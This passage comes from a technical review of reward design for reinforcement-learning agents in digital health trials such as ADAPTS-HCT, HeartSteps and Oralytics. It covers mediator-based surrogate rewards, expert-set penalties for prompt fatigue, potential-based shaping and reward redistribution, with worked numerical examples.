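$$M = i_1 + aA + e_1, \qquad R = i_2 + c'A + bM + e_2$$

The indirect effect of the message is ab and the direct effect is c′. Let c be the plain estimate, the difference in average reward with and without a message. As *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* explains, ordinary least squares with no missing data always gives

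$$c = c' + ab$$

For example, suppose that after 1,000 decisions the average reward is 0.04 lower with a message than without one, although the true effect is +0.06. If the message's fitted effect on M is 0.25 and the fitted weight on M is 0.28, the indirect effect is 0.07. The fitted direct effect will then be −0.11, so the total is −0.04, the same estimate the designers would have got by ignoring the mediator.

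This is because least squares makes the prediction errors average zero both among the decisions with a message and among those without one. Each group's average predicted reward therefore equals its average real reward, so comparing predictions gives the same answer as comparing outcomes. The equality is exact only for this simple kind of regression. *Examination of the Relationship between Psychosocial Mediators and Intervention Effects*, a study of a prevention programme in middle schools, points out that it does not hold in multilevel models or in logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. But changing the type of regression does not restore the benefit.

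Nearly all of the noise is in the estimate of the direct effect, which has a variance of 4.04/n in the example, compared with 0.40/n for the indirect effect. Setting the direct effect to zero removes that noise, but also removes any real direct effect. The reduction from 9,500 decisions to 870 therefore comes from the designers' assumption that the graph has no arrow for the direct effect, and measuring the mediator alone would not have been enough.

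Guo and Perković (2020), in *Efficient Least Squares for Estimating Total Effects under Linearity and Causal Sufficiency*, show how correct causal assumptions can reduce the variance of an estimate. For linear causal models with no unmeasured common causes, they estimate effects by regressing variables on their causes in the graph. In large samples, their estimator has the lowest variance of any in a broad class that includes the usual method of adjusting for covariates. The result holds even when errors are not normally distributed, but it requires a correct graph.

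Designers can also shrink the direct effect towards zero without removing it. Suppose its prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. After 1,000 decisions, the data estimate has a variance of 0.00404, so the posterior mean is only about 9% of that estimate, and most of the reduction in variance remains. After 100,000 decisions, it is about 91%. This seems a sensible compromise for a trial that might grow, since the graph's assumption has most influence when data are scarce and less as they accumulate.

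The care-partner agent's reward in ADAPTS-HCT does something similar, perhaps unintentionally, because its formula includes a weight on the message itself. As the data outweigh the prior, much of the noise that the prediction removed can return through that weight. The rewards would still look smooth from one day to the next, but those on days with a message would all share the same error.

An agent can use a mediator without assuming surrogacy at all. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, keep the real outcome as the objective and suppose that measuring it is expensive. After each action their agent sees the surrogate for free, then pays for the real outcome with some probability ρ. It learns from

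$$\Phi = h + \frac{Q}{\rho}\,(R - h)$$

where h is the outcome predicted from the surrogate, and Q is 1 if the agent measures the real outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the prediction is 0.6, the real outcome is 1, and the agent measures a quarter of the time. Φ is 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.2 when it measures and 0.6 when it doesn't, which averages to 1. The average would still be 1 if the prediction were terrible.

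This safety comes with more noise. If the agent measures every outcome, the prediction cancels and Φ is the real reward, with all of its noise. If it measures a quarter of them in the earlier example, Φ has a variance of 0.09 + 4 = 4.09 per decision. Ignoring the surrogate and using only the measured quarter would be equivalent to a variance of 4.36. The mediator that cut the variance twelvefold under surrogacy now cuts it by about 6%. Without the surrogacy assumption, a mediator has to predict the outcome well to be useful, even though the mediators that reduce variance most under that assumption are those that predict badly.

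Lee and Kosorok get more out of the surrogate by using it to choose which outcomes to measure. They construct a problem with two actions in which the surrogate never reveals the better action, but does reveal whether the real outcome will be informative in a given round. An agent that sees the surrogate before deciding whether to measure the outcome can keep its total losses bounded, however long the run. If the agent must decide before seeing the surrogate, its worst-case losses grow in proportion to the length of the run divided by the measurement budget. They also ran their method on 22,417 rounds of video recommendations, where the surrogate was whether a user watched for more than seven seconds. As the budget increased from 2% to 24% of outcomes, the method's advantage over a version that chose its measurements without the surrogate grew and then shrank.

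### Learning the reward during the run

*Mediator-Based Reward Design in Online Contextual Bandit*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns the variance argument into a result about an agent's performance. It starts by observing that different reward functions can have the same best policy even though some are much easier to learn from. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward an agent loses over a run compared with always taking the best action. A less noisy reward lets the agent rule out bad actions after fewer tries, so its regret is lower.

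How the mediators relate to the reward is unknown at the start of a run. The paper therefore adds an online reward-design agent, which learns the surrogate reward as data come in, while a bandit learns which actions earn it. This combination improves the bandit's regret guarantee. Simulations based on data from HeartSteps V1, the six-week study of the activity app, support the theory.

The message example shows why a surrogate can still help in a short run when surrogacy fails, as the paper also finds. Suppose the message has a direct effect d that the surrogate leaves out. The mean squared error in estimating the message's effect is then about 0.40/n + d² with the surrogate and 4.36/n with the plain estimate. The surrogate is more accurate until n reaches 3.96/d², which is 4,400 decisions if d is 0.03, half the size of the indirect effect, and about 400 if d is 0.1.

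Over 350 decisions, the number the relationship agent makes in the ADAPTS-HCT pilot, the surrogate could therefore miss a direct effect of up to about 0.106 and still have a lower mean squared error than the plain estimate. But mean squared error is a poor guide to choosing actions. If the omitted effect were −0.1, the true effect of a message would be −0.04. The surrogate's estimate would centre on +0.06, and an agent that followed it would nearly always send the harmful message. The plain estimate would have a slightly larger error but would get the sign right about 64% of the time. Whether a surrogate is worthwhile in a short run depends on the likely direction of the missing effect as well as its size.

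Some algorithms limit the harm that bad surrogate rewards can do. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) considers an agent that chooses which of K language models should answer a query. In each round, the agent receives the real reward and m surrogate rewards from a model trained offline. The regret bound is the smaller of two quantities, one for using the surrogates and one for ignoring them, so a bad surrogate cannot make the guarantee worse than that of an ordinary bandit algorithm. If the surrogates are accurate, the bound behaves as if there were K/(m + 1) language models instead of K. With ten language models and four surrogate rewards, it falls by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This protection is probably harder to get in a health trial, where the real result of an action may arrive weeks later, mixed up with the results of many other actions.

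### Several agents with one outcome

The argument so far assumes one agent. Xu shows that the obvious extension to several agents fails, and proves a version that works. In Xu's model each agent i has its own mediator, and the shared reward is a weighted sum of the mediators plus noise:

$$R = \sum_i \theta_i M_i + \varepsilon$$

The mediators also have additive effects on the next state, so each agent could be rewarded with its own term, θᵢMᵢ. In ADAPTS-HCT, the care-partner agent's reward would then always be zero, because θ is zero for distress.

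A single agent would not have this problem. Its Q-function adds up all later rewards, so a calmer parent today would get credit for extra doses next week. When designers split the reward among separate agents, those extra doses count toward the relationship agent's reward but not the care-partner agent's.

Xu's repair starts by proving that the joint Q-function is a sum of separate functions, one for each agent's action. Let βᵢⱼ be the effect of agent i's mediator on agent j's part of the value at the next step. The corrected reward is

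$$R_i = M_i\Big(\theta_i + \gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_{ij}\Big)$$

Each agent's reward is now its mediator's direct effect on the outcome plus the discounted effect on what the other agents can achieve next. The sum leaves out the agent's own future value because its later rewards already include it. Xu proves that these rewards keep the difference in long-run value between any two of an agent's actions the same as in the original problem.

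Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of distress lowers the relationship agent's next-step value by 0.4 doses, and γ is 0.9. The weight on distress is then 0 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.36. A message that lowers distress by 0.3 raises the care-partner agent's reward by about 0.11, but would not change the uncorrected reward.

However, the βs depend on the best joint policy, which the agents are still trying to find. Xu avoids this problem in ADAPTS-HCT because distress is a single number, so only the sign of its weight matters, and the causal graph shows the sign. The 2024 design could therefore reward the agent for low distress. Once burden counts as well, the agent also needs the sizes of the weights. The theorem also requires the agents' effects to add up. If a game does more good when the parent is calm, the Q-function no longer splits into one piece per agent.

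### A reward that the app rarely observes

In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues use a predicted reward in a setting where the real one is often missing. They want the HeartSteps app to increase users' commitment to being active, which it can measure only by sending a survey. Surveys reduce engagement with the app, and so do too many walking suggestions. Each day the agent decides whether to send a survey and then whether to suggest a walk.

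Following the surrogate index, a method for predicting long-term effects from short-term measures, the team replaces the day's commitment with

$$\hat R_t = \theta_0 + \theta_1 M_t + \theta_2 E_t + \theta_3 \hat R_{t-1}$$

M is the logarithm of the number of steps in the half hour after the suggestion time, E is engagement, and the last term is the estimated commitment from the day before. The formula gives no weight to the suggestion or the survey, so it fully imposes the surrogacy assumption and keeps the entire reduction in variance.

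On paper, the predicted reward varies far less than the real one. In the earlier HeartSteps data that the team used for its priors, the weight on steps is 0.029, and the noise variance is 0.972 for steps and 0.240 for commitment. Variation in steps therefore adds only about 0.0008 to the variance of commitment. Leaving engagement aside, the predicted reward would be roughly 300 times less variable than the real one for a user whose previous commitment the app knew.

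But an agent needs a good estimate of the weight on steps to get that benefit, and here its estimate is very uncertain. The team gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the size of the weight on steps. The agent therefore starts with a nearly 40% probability that more steps go with less commitment. Even 100 days of daily surveys from one user would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.045. The weight of 0.3 in the invented example was easy to estimate, but this one is ten times smaller, so data from a single user is probably not enough to get most of the theoretical benefit.

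The simulations compare policies for sending surveys to 42 simulated users, each modelled on a HeartSteps participant. When surveys didn't reduce engagement, sending one every day gave the best results, and the agent that chose when to survey came close. When surveys reduced engagement, either that agent or one that never sent surveys did best, depending on the sizes of the effects. The agent that chose when to survey estimated the reward weights almost as accurately as the one that surveyed daily, and the agent that never surveyed estimated them much less accurately. Learning to predict the reward evidently still requires some real outcomes, though perhaps not many. Because the simulations compare survey policies, they can't show how much the predicted reward itself helped.

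The HeartSteps researchers expect to keep using mediators this way. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in deployed systems, describes their preparations for a fifth deployment of the app. A causal graph helps the team find short-term outcomes that could plausibly mediate long-term outcomes that are too rare or arrive too late for online learning. The team can also use the graph to build simulations that test how much an algorithm depends on particular causal assumptions.

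Gao and colleagues compared an agent using a simplified model of how the user's state changes with one using a more accurate model, in a second simulator where walking suggestions affect commitment directly. The two agents earned almost the same reward, and the simplified one's results varied less, which supports using simple models when data are scarce. They turned off the predicted reward for this test because the actions no longer worked only through the mediators. That was the right choice under their theory, but it means the test did not cover a predicted reward whose graph is missing an arrow.

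## Charging the agent for delayed harm with an expert-set penalty

A designer who expects too many messages to wear people out can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever experts think a message will do harm later. The agent remains a contextual bandit. The mediator-based rewards in ADAPTS-HCT require a model of how an action affects the outcome, but a penalty requires only a rule for when to apply it and how large it should be.

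In HeartSteps, Liao and colleagues gave their bandit a term that approximates the effect of the current suggestion on later rewards, based on how many suggestions the person has had recently (the dose). Two people with the same recent dose therefore count as equally tired of the app, even if one goes for a walk every day and the other never does. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* notes this limitation, and also that the HeartSteps team did not test the term on simulated users who lose interest or explain how to set its parameters. The paper's own design, for the toothbrushing app Oralytics, is meant to address all three problems.

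### What Oralytics is meant to improve

Oralytics is for people at risk of dental disease. A Bluetooth toothbrush records how long they brush and how hard they press. Twice a day, an hour before the person's usual brushing time, an agent decides whether to send a prompt, such as a motivational message or feedback on recent brushing. Each person takes part for 70 days, so the agent makes 140 decisions about them. The true objective is the total brushing quality over those decisions, where the quality of one session is

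$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

B is the number of seconds the person brushes, and P is the number of seconds they press too hard. Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130, and someone who skips the session scores 0. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds. The score is capped at 180, so the agent gains nothing by getting people to over-brush.

In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept that prompts probably affect later brushing, but they chose a bandit because the data are scarce and noisy. They also cite earlier work showing that an agent with little data can choose better actions if it uses a discount factor lower than the true one. A bandit is the extreme case, with a discount factor of zero.

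### When the agent pays, and how much

The surrogate reward is quality minus a cost, R = Q − C. If the app sends nothing, C is zero. If it sends a prompt,

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B > 111]\;\mathbb{1}[\bar A > 0.5] \;+\; \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A > 0.8]$$

where 𝟙[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the last 14 decisions, or one week, and Ā is the share of those decisions at which the app sent a prompt. The agent pays ξ₁ for prompting a good brusher who has recently had prompts about half the time, and ξ₂ for prompting anyone who has had them about 80% of the time. Good brushers have a lower threshold because the experts thought that prompts would annoy them sooner.

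Both averages give recent decisions more weight. The latest decision has a weight of 0.111, and each earlier one has 13/14 of the weight of the decision after it, down to 0.042 for the oldest. Prompts at the six latest decisions are therefore enough to take Ā past 0.5, but it takes nine if they all came at the start of the week. If the app sends a prompt every morning and none in the evening, Ā is 0.48 each morning and 0.52 each evening. The agent can thus send a good brusher one prompt a day without a penalty, but a second one would incur a penalty of ξ₁.

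The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study, after the designers capped sessions at 120 seconds. It is quite hard to reach because a missed session counts as zero. Someone who always brushes for 120 seconds but skipped last night averages about 107 seconds, so they do not count as a good brusher this morning.

The designers provisionally set both charges at 100, and later deployed the app with ξ₁ = 80 and ξ₂ = 40. The table compares a good brusher with a poor one, supposing that a prompt would add 10 seconds to the next session:

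| Recent quality (B̄) | Recent prompts (Ā) | Charge at 100 and 100 | Charge at 80 and 40 | Net gain from a prompt at 80 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 seconds | 0.60 | 100 | 80 | −70 |
| 60 seconds | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 130 seconds | 0.85 | 200 | 120 | −110 |
| 60 seconds | 0.85 | 100 | 40 | −30 |

Wherever these charges apply, they clearly outweigh the benefit of an average prompt. In the simulations that Trella and colleagues used to finalise the design, a prompt added between 8 and 19 seconds on average.

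### The penalty as a stand-in for future value

An agent that plans ahead should send a prompt if the immediate gain is larger than the loss in future value. In the notation of the Bellman equation, it should send if

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid s, \text{send}] - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid s, \text{wait}] > \eta(s)$$

$$\eta(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s, \text{wait}] - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s, \text{send}]\big)$$

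An ordinary bandit behaves as if η were zero everywhere. A bandit trained on Q − C sends if the immediate gain is larger than C(s), so it follows the best policy if C equals η in every state. It still follows the best policy when C and η differ, as long as both are below or both are above the immediate gain in each state.

In the invented app from earlier, which sends a message in the morning, the evening or both, a wide range of morning charges meets this condition. A morning message adds 0.10 doses at once but leaves the patient tired, a loss of 0.20 doses in the evening if γ is 1. Any morning charge above 0.10 makes the bandit wait, which is the right choice. The right evening charge is zero, because nothing follows that decision. A designer who charged 0.20 at both times would stop all messages and get 1.20 doses a day, the same as with no charge, while the best policy gets 1.30.

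*Reward Design* calls the Oralytics penalty a "crude proxy" for η, and its timing is certainly rough. η should fall towards zero as the 70 days run out, because there is less future brushing to protect, but the penalty is the same on the last day as in the second week. The agent is also not penalized for the prompts that take someone up to the threshold, although these presumably cause much of the delayed harm.

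Another limitation of the Oralytics reward is that C can never be negative. If prompts help people form a habit, η is negative, and the reward should include a bonus for sending a prompt.

The penalty also does not reduce noise. C is fixed for a given state and action, so the surrogate reward varies exactly as much as brushing quality does. Unlike a reward predicted from mediators, the penalty corrects only for the bandit ignoring the delayed effects of its actions.

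### A step that the agent fits with a straight line

The agent fits a linear regression to the surrogate reward, estimating the gain from a prompt as a weighted sum of the time of day, B̄, Ā, whether the person opened the app the day before, and a constant. A weighted sum of these terms cannot reproduce a penalty that jumps from 0 to 80 at a threshold, so the regression spreads the penalty over nearby states.

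If a good brusher's Ā is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 equally often and ξ₁ is 80, the true penalties are 0, 0 and 80, but the best-fitting straight line gives −13, 27 and 67. If a prompt really adds 10 seconds, the agent will estimate a gain of 23 at the lowest level of prompting, a loss of 17 at the middle level and a loss of 57 at the highest. It will then avoid prompts at the middle level, where the designers intended no penalty.

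This is probably why the size of the penalty matters. If the agent could represent the threshold exactly, a penalty of 20 would stop a 10-second prompt just as well as one of 80. With the straight line, a penalty of 20 leaves an estimated gain of about 3 seconds at the middle level, so the agent still tends to send the prompt. Spreading the penalty may help, since it makes the agent cut back before the person reaches the threshold. But the designers can't easily tell from the formula which prompts the penalty will discourage.

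A simple alternative is to fit the regression to brushing quality alone and subtract the known penalty only when the agent makes a decision. The thresholds would then stay sharp, and the agent would not use data to learn a formula that its designers wrote.

### Tuning the charges on simulated brushers

The team chose ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulation, scoring each pair of charges by the brushing quality it produced and leaving the charges themselves out of the score. *Reward Design* links this approach to the optimal reward problem from Sorg's 2011 thesis, which separates the designer's goal from the reward the agent learns from. An agent with limited data or foresight can sometimes do better at the designer's goal by learning from a different reward.

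The simulated users came from ROBAS 3, a study that recorded the brushing of 13 people who received no prompts. The team fitted a model to each person's sessions, including the many they missed. They then had to invent the effects of prompts, and used the weights in those models to guide their choice of plausible sizes. In the simulation, a prompt can do harm only by making later prompts less effective, never by making the next session worse.

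That harm, which the team calls habituation, begins when a simulated user meets either of the conditions in the penalty. From the next decision on, the simulator multiplies the effect of prompts by a factor E. After a week, it checks whether the user still meets a condition. If so, it multiplies the effect by E again, and otherwise it restores the original effect. The team tried E = 0.8 (mild), 0.5 (moderate) and 0, which makes prompts useless until the user recovers.

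The team tried values from 0 to 180 in steps of 20 for each of the two penalty strengths, which gives 100 pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 simulated trials with 72 users and 140 decisions per user. They compared the pairs on average quality and the 25th percentile across users, to check that people who brush badly also benefit.

Zero penalty was the worst choice in every grid. The colour scales in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* show roughly how much the charges mattered, in seconds per session:

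| Habituation | Average quality, worst to best charges | 25th percentile, worst to best charges |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (E = 0.8) | 99 to 105 | 72 to 86 |
| Moderate (E = 0.5) | 86 to 98 | 60 to 80 |
| Severe (E = 0) | 84 to 96 | 60 to 76 |

The more harm the team assumed habituation would do, the higher the best charges tended to be. With mild habituation, the best charge for prompting good brushers was zero, since the extra prompts helped more than they harmed. It was also zero for the 25th percentile, because people who brush badly rarely met the condition for that charge. The team set both charges to 100 as a compromise and planned to revisit them as more data came in.

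This is weaker support for a penalty than it looks, because the simulated users tire at exactly the penalty's thresholds of 111 seconds, 0.5 and 0.8. The simulations therefore show that a penalty helps when the experts have correctly guessed when people tire. They don't show what happens if real users tire at a third of that dose, or respond more to the content of the prompts than to their number. All three strengths also assume some habituation, so the team did not simulate users who never tire, for whom a penalty could only do harm, by holding back useful prompts.

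The timing in the simulator is another reason for doubt. By the time the agent is first penalized for a prompt, the user has already met the condition, and the effect of later prompts will fall whether or not the agent sends this one. Withholding the prompt can only help the user recover a week later. Any benefit before then must come from the linear regression, which makes the agent less likely to send prompts below the threshold.

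### The reward in the 2023–24 trial

Before the main trial, nine people used a test version of Oralytics for 35 days. In their data, people who had received more prompts recently tended to brush for longer, which suggested that no penalty was needed. The correlation may not be causal, because the test version chose prompts partly based on recent brushing. The same data suggested that a prompt made the next session worse. Trella and colleagues call this result nonsensical, and it made them less confident in the correlation. They kept a penalty but reduced ξ₁ to 80 and ξ₂ to 40, which still did well in simulation.

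By then the team had a better simulator, built from data on 31 people, with 12 settings that varied the size of a prompt's effect, the strength of habituation, and whether behaviour changed during the study. It also assumed much smaller effects, a quarter or an eighth the size of the other weights. The choice of penalties now mattered less. Within any one setting, the best and worst pairs of penalties differed by only about one to three seconds per session, on an average of 63 to 76 seconds.

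The average over 100 simulated trials has a standard error of nearly half a second. Unless the team reused the same random draws for every pair, it could not reliably distinguish 80 and 40 from neighbouring values. The evidence for these particular numbers is therefore weak, although a moderate error in them would have made little difference under the team's assumptions.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. A software fault spoiled the data of seven, which left 72 for analysis. One shared model learned from all patients' data and updated every Sunday. At each decision, the agent sent a prompt with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model's estimated probability that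 the prompt would help. These limits kept enough randomness in the data for researchers to estimate the effects of prompts afterwards.

To find out what the agent had learned, the team looked at 16 combinations of time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and app use. For each one, they reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where a prompt made no difference in that situation, and checked whether the agent's real estimates stood out from the simulated ones. They highlight three results:

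- Prompts helped in the evening if the person had been brushing badly (about 28 seconds on average), had received prompts at about 20% of recent decisions and had not opened the app the day before.
- Prompts did not help in the morning if the person had been brushing well (about 100 seconds), had received prompts at about 45% of recent decisions and had opened the app the day before.
- In another situation the agent's estimate rose steadily and looked like learning, but the simulations without any effect produced much the same pattern.

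The result for good brushers in the morning fits the experts' view that people who brush well need fewer prompts. However, the agent estimates the surrogate reward, and this situation is just below both thresholds for the good-brusher penalty. Some of the low value could therefore come from the regression spreading the penalty to this situation. The comparison with simulated trials accounts for this if those trials included the same penalty, as they presumably did.

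### How often the penalty could apply

The team chose the values for these 16 situations from the quartiles of the trial data. The upper quartiles were about 0.45 for Ā and about 100 seconds for recent quality. The good-brusher penalty requires Ā above 0.5 and quality above 111 seconds, so it could have applied at fewer than a quarter of decisions, or fewer than one in sixteen if recent prompts and recent quality were unrelated.

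The penalty for prompting anyone at all applies only when Ā is above 0.8. The agent's probability of sending a prompt was never higher than 0.8, so even for someone prompted with that probability for weeks, Ā would have been above the threshold only about half the time.

The penalty may have kept the number of prompts down, but the designers also set the agent to send prompts only about 30% of the time when it expected no benefit. That setting alone would keep most people well below the thresholds, so an otherwise identical agent without the penalty might have sent nearly the same prompts. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the penalty was a good idea.

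Some prompts were beyond the agent's control. A phone downloaded new decisions only when its owner opened the app, and once its schedule was more than two weeks old, it decided each prompt by coin toss, regardless of the penalty. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which uses the trial's data to study timing, notes that people's actual brushing times can drift from the ones they gave at the start. A prompt that arrives after the person has brushed cannot improve that session, but it still raises Ā.

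### What rests on judgement

The main practical advantage of a penalty is that the agent has no extra parameters to learn during the trial. Experts can also read the rule and object to it before the trial starts, which is harder with a value function that the agent learns as it goes. For a team with 70 participants and a preregistered algorithm, a penalty is a reasonable compromise, particularly since people may stop using the app if the agent prompts them too often.

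But the data never correct the penalties in Oralytics, which stay at 80 and 40 however people respond. In ADAPTS-HCT, by contrast, evidence from the first families can outweigh a bad guess about how much burden matters. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes how the Oralytics team monitored the running system for software faults, which do not include a badly chosen penalty. If prompts do not wear people out, the agent will keep incurring penalties for a harm that does not exist, even with more participants.

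Because the trial randomised its prompts, researchers could check the experts' belief by estimating whether a prompt has less effect on people who have recently had many. They could then use the answer to set the penalty for the next version. Their estimates would be least certain at high doses, where the penalty applies, because the agent rarely sent anyone that many prompts. A future trial could give some people more prompts for a few weeks, if they agreed.

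The main analysis of the 2023–24 trial does not seem to have appeared yet, so there is no published estimate of how much Oralytics improved brushing. Tundra Space's entry for *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* describes a larger randomised trial of the app, with 230 participants, starting in January 2026 and expected to finish in September 2027. According to Veeva's entry for the same trial, *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the main outcome is the change over 19 weeks in how well people keep to the recommended frequency and duration of brushing. The trial compares the whole coaching programme, including feedback and small incentives, with standard instruction. It could show that the programme works, but isolating the effect of the penalty would require comparing versions of the agent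 with and without it.

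## Keeping the true objective and changing only how reward reaches each decision

The Oralytics penalty and the predicted rewards in ADAPTS-HCT replace the outcome with something else. If the experts have drawn the wrong graph or chosen the wrong thresholds, the agent may learn the wrong behaviour however long it runs. Some designers therefore keep the true objective and use causal knowledge only to help the agent learn faster. They may give some of the reward early, divide a late reward among the decisions that produced it, or choose more carefully what the agent tracks.

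### A bonus that cancels out

Potential-based shaping starts with a function Φ, the potential, which scores how promising each state is. At every step the agent gets its ordinary reward plus the discounted potential of the new state, minus the potential of the old one:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

An agent that moves to a more promising state gets a bonus at once, and loses it again if it later moves to a worse one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that these bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. To see why, add them up over a run of T steps:

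$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a run that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this term is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking. Starting the sum at any later state s gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the ranking of actions within each state doesn't change either.

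In a run that ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and the agent's actions affect the final state. Over 36 weeks with a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the final potential has a weight of 0.9³⁶, or about 0.02, which is negligible from the first week. With five weeks left, the weight is 0.59. An agent given the trial's end date could then work towards a final state that looks promising but has no further use. Setting the final potential to zero removes the problem, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) includes this condition in its version of the theorem for runs of fixed length.

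In the invented app, a morning message adds 0.10 doses but tires the patient, which reduces evening doses by 0.20. Suppose that γ is 1, the app always sends an evening message, and the potential is 1.30 in the morning and zero at the end of the day. An ideal potential for the evening is the number of doses still to come, which is 0.70 for a rested patient and 0.50 for a tired one. A bad potential might swap these two numbers.

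| Reward | Morning message: morning, evening | Total | No morning message: morning, evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60, 0.70 | 1.30 |
| With the ideal potential | −0.10, 0 | −0.10 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| With the reversed potential | 0.10, −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20, 0.20 | 0 |

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which Ng and colleagues recommended using. With this potential, the morning reward alone is higher for waiting, so even a contextual bandit would make the right choice. The two morning rewards differ by 0.10, which is the future loss minus the immediate gain. The Oralytics penalty is meant to approximate that future loss.

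With the reversed potential, sending a message earns more reward in the morning, but waiting still earns more in total. An agent that plans ahead will therefore wait once it has learned about the evening's loss. A bandit would keep sending messages because it learns only from the immediate reward. So a bad potential slows an agent's learning without changing its goal, provided the agent plans ahead and the run is long enough for it to recover.

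The cancellation happens within each run separately, even when the potentials are built from a wrong graph or a poor estimate.

### Potentials from records with hidden causes

If designers knew the value function of the best policy, they wouldn't need a learning agent. They can try to estimate that function from old records of decisions, but the people who made those decisions often knew things that weren't recorded.

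Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a hallway in small or big steps. When the robot is unsteady, the step size that would steady it varies at random. A demonstrator can see which size is needed, but the robot that later learns from the records cannot. The table shows different estimates of each state's value and the bonus that shaping would give the robot for becoming steady.

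| Source of the values | Unsteady | Steady | Bonus for becoming steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values for the learning robot | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Records of a skilled demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Records of an unskilled demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Causal upper bound from both records | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

Standard methods applied to the unskilled demonstrator's records would heavily penalise the robot for steadying itself. More records would not help, because an unrecorded factor affects both the step size and its result.

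The causal upper bound avoids guessing what the hidden cause did. For each action, it uses the recorded results for the cases in which the demonstrator took that action, and assumes the best possible result for all the others:

$$\bar V(s) = \max_a \Big[ P(a \mid s)\big(\tilde R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,\bar V(s')\big) + P(\text{not } a \mid s)\big(b + \max_{s'} \bar V(s')\big) \Big]$$

Here P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator chose action a in state s, R̃ is the average recorded reward, and b is the largest possible reward.

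Suppose clinic staff messaged 40% of patients, and that 70% of the patients they messaged and 60% of the others took their next dose. The upper bound for sending a message is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88, since every patient who got no message might have taken the dose if messaged. The upper bound for staying silent is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. If this were the only decision, the potential of the state would be the larger bound, 0.88. Designers with several sets of records can compute a bound from each and keep the lowest.

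Li and colleagues prefer a potential that is too high to one that is too low, because an agent that overrates a state will visit it and discover the error, while an agent that underrates one may stay away. They prove a regret bound for a learner that uses such potentials. For actions that the potential is good enough to rule out early, the bound grows with the fifth power of the run's length instead of the sixth. Those exponents describe a worst case, so they are a poor guide to the improvement in any actual trial.

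The method was also tested in small grid worlds where the demonstrators could see the wind and the learner could not. In an empty grid, it did no better than shaping with ordinary value estimates. In three grids with lava, ordinary estimates slowed the learner down because one set of records came from a demonstrator who took a risky route only when the air was still. The method's upper bounds led the learner to the safe route much sooner.

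*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the method to robots whose joints can move by any amount. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop without access to the angle of its thigh joint, which the demonstrator had. Without shaping, it reaches less than half the performance of a robot with full information. Juliani and colleagues report that, on several such tasks, learning with their potentials outperforms both unshaped learning and shaping that ignores hidden causes.

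The extension needs approximations because any exact movement has zero probability and no computer can check every possible next state. Juliani and colleagues average over the demonstrator's actions instead of taking the best one, and consider only nearby states. The result may no longer be a true upper bound, but because it enters the reward only as a potential, errors in it can't change the best policy.

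Most of the digital health projects described so far randomise their messages, so they need these bounds less. The bounds would matter more for a team with only clinic records, but they might be loose in that case because the formula repeats its optimistic assumption at every step.

### Splitting one reward among many decisions

Shaping can provide earlier feedback about a future outcome, but it doesn't identify which of a week's decisions deserve the credit. Reward redistribution gives each decision a share of the late reward. The best-known version is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019. It trains a neural network to predict the final outcome from the sequence of events so far, and credits each step with the resulting change in the prediction.

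Suppose a model predicts on Monday that a patient's weekly score will be 4.0. A walk on Tuesday raises the prediction to 4.3 and another on Friday raises it to 4.6, so each decision receives a reward of 0.3. The actual score is 4.3. The rewards total 0.6, but the score is only 0.3 above Monday's prediction.

If the designers subtract the error of 0.3 at the end of the week, the total reward is the real outcome minus Monday's prediction. This is shaping with the prediction as the potential, so the same proof applies however inaccurate the model is. If they leave the error out, the agent maximises the model's final prediction, and the fitted model becomes a surrogate reward. Subtracting the error preserves the true objective, but it also brings back all the noise the model had removed, all at once at the end of the week.

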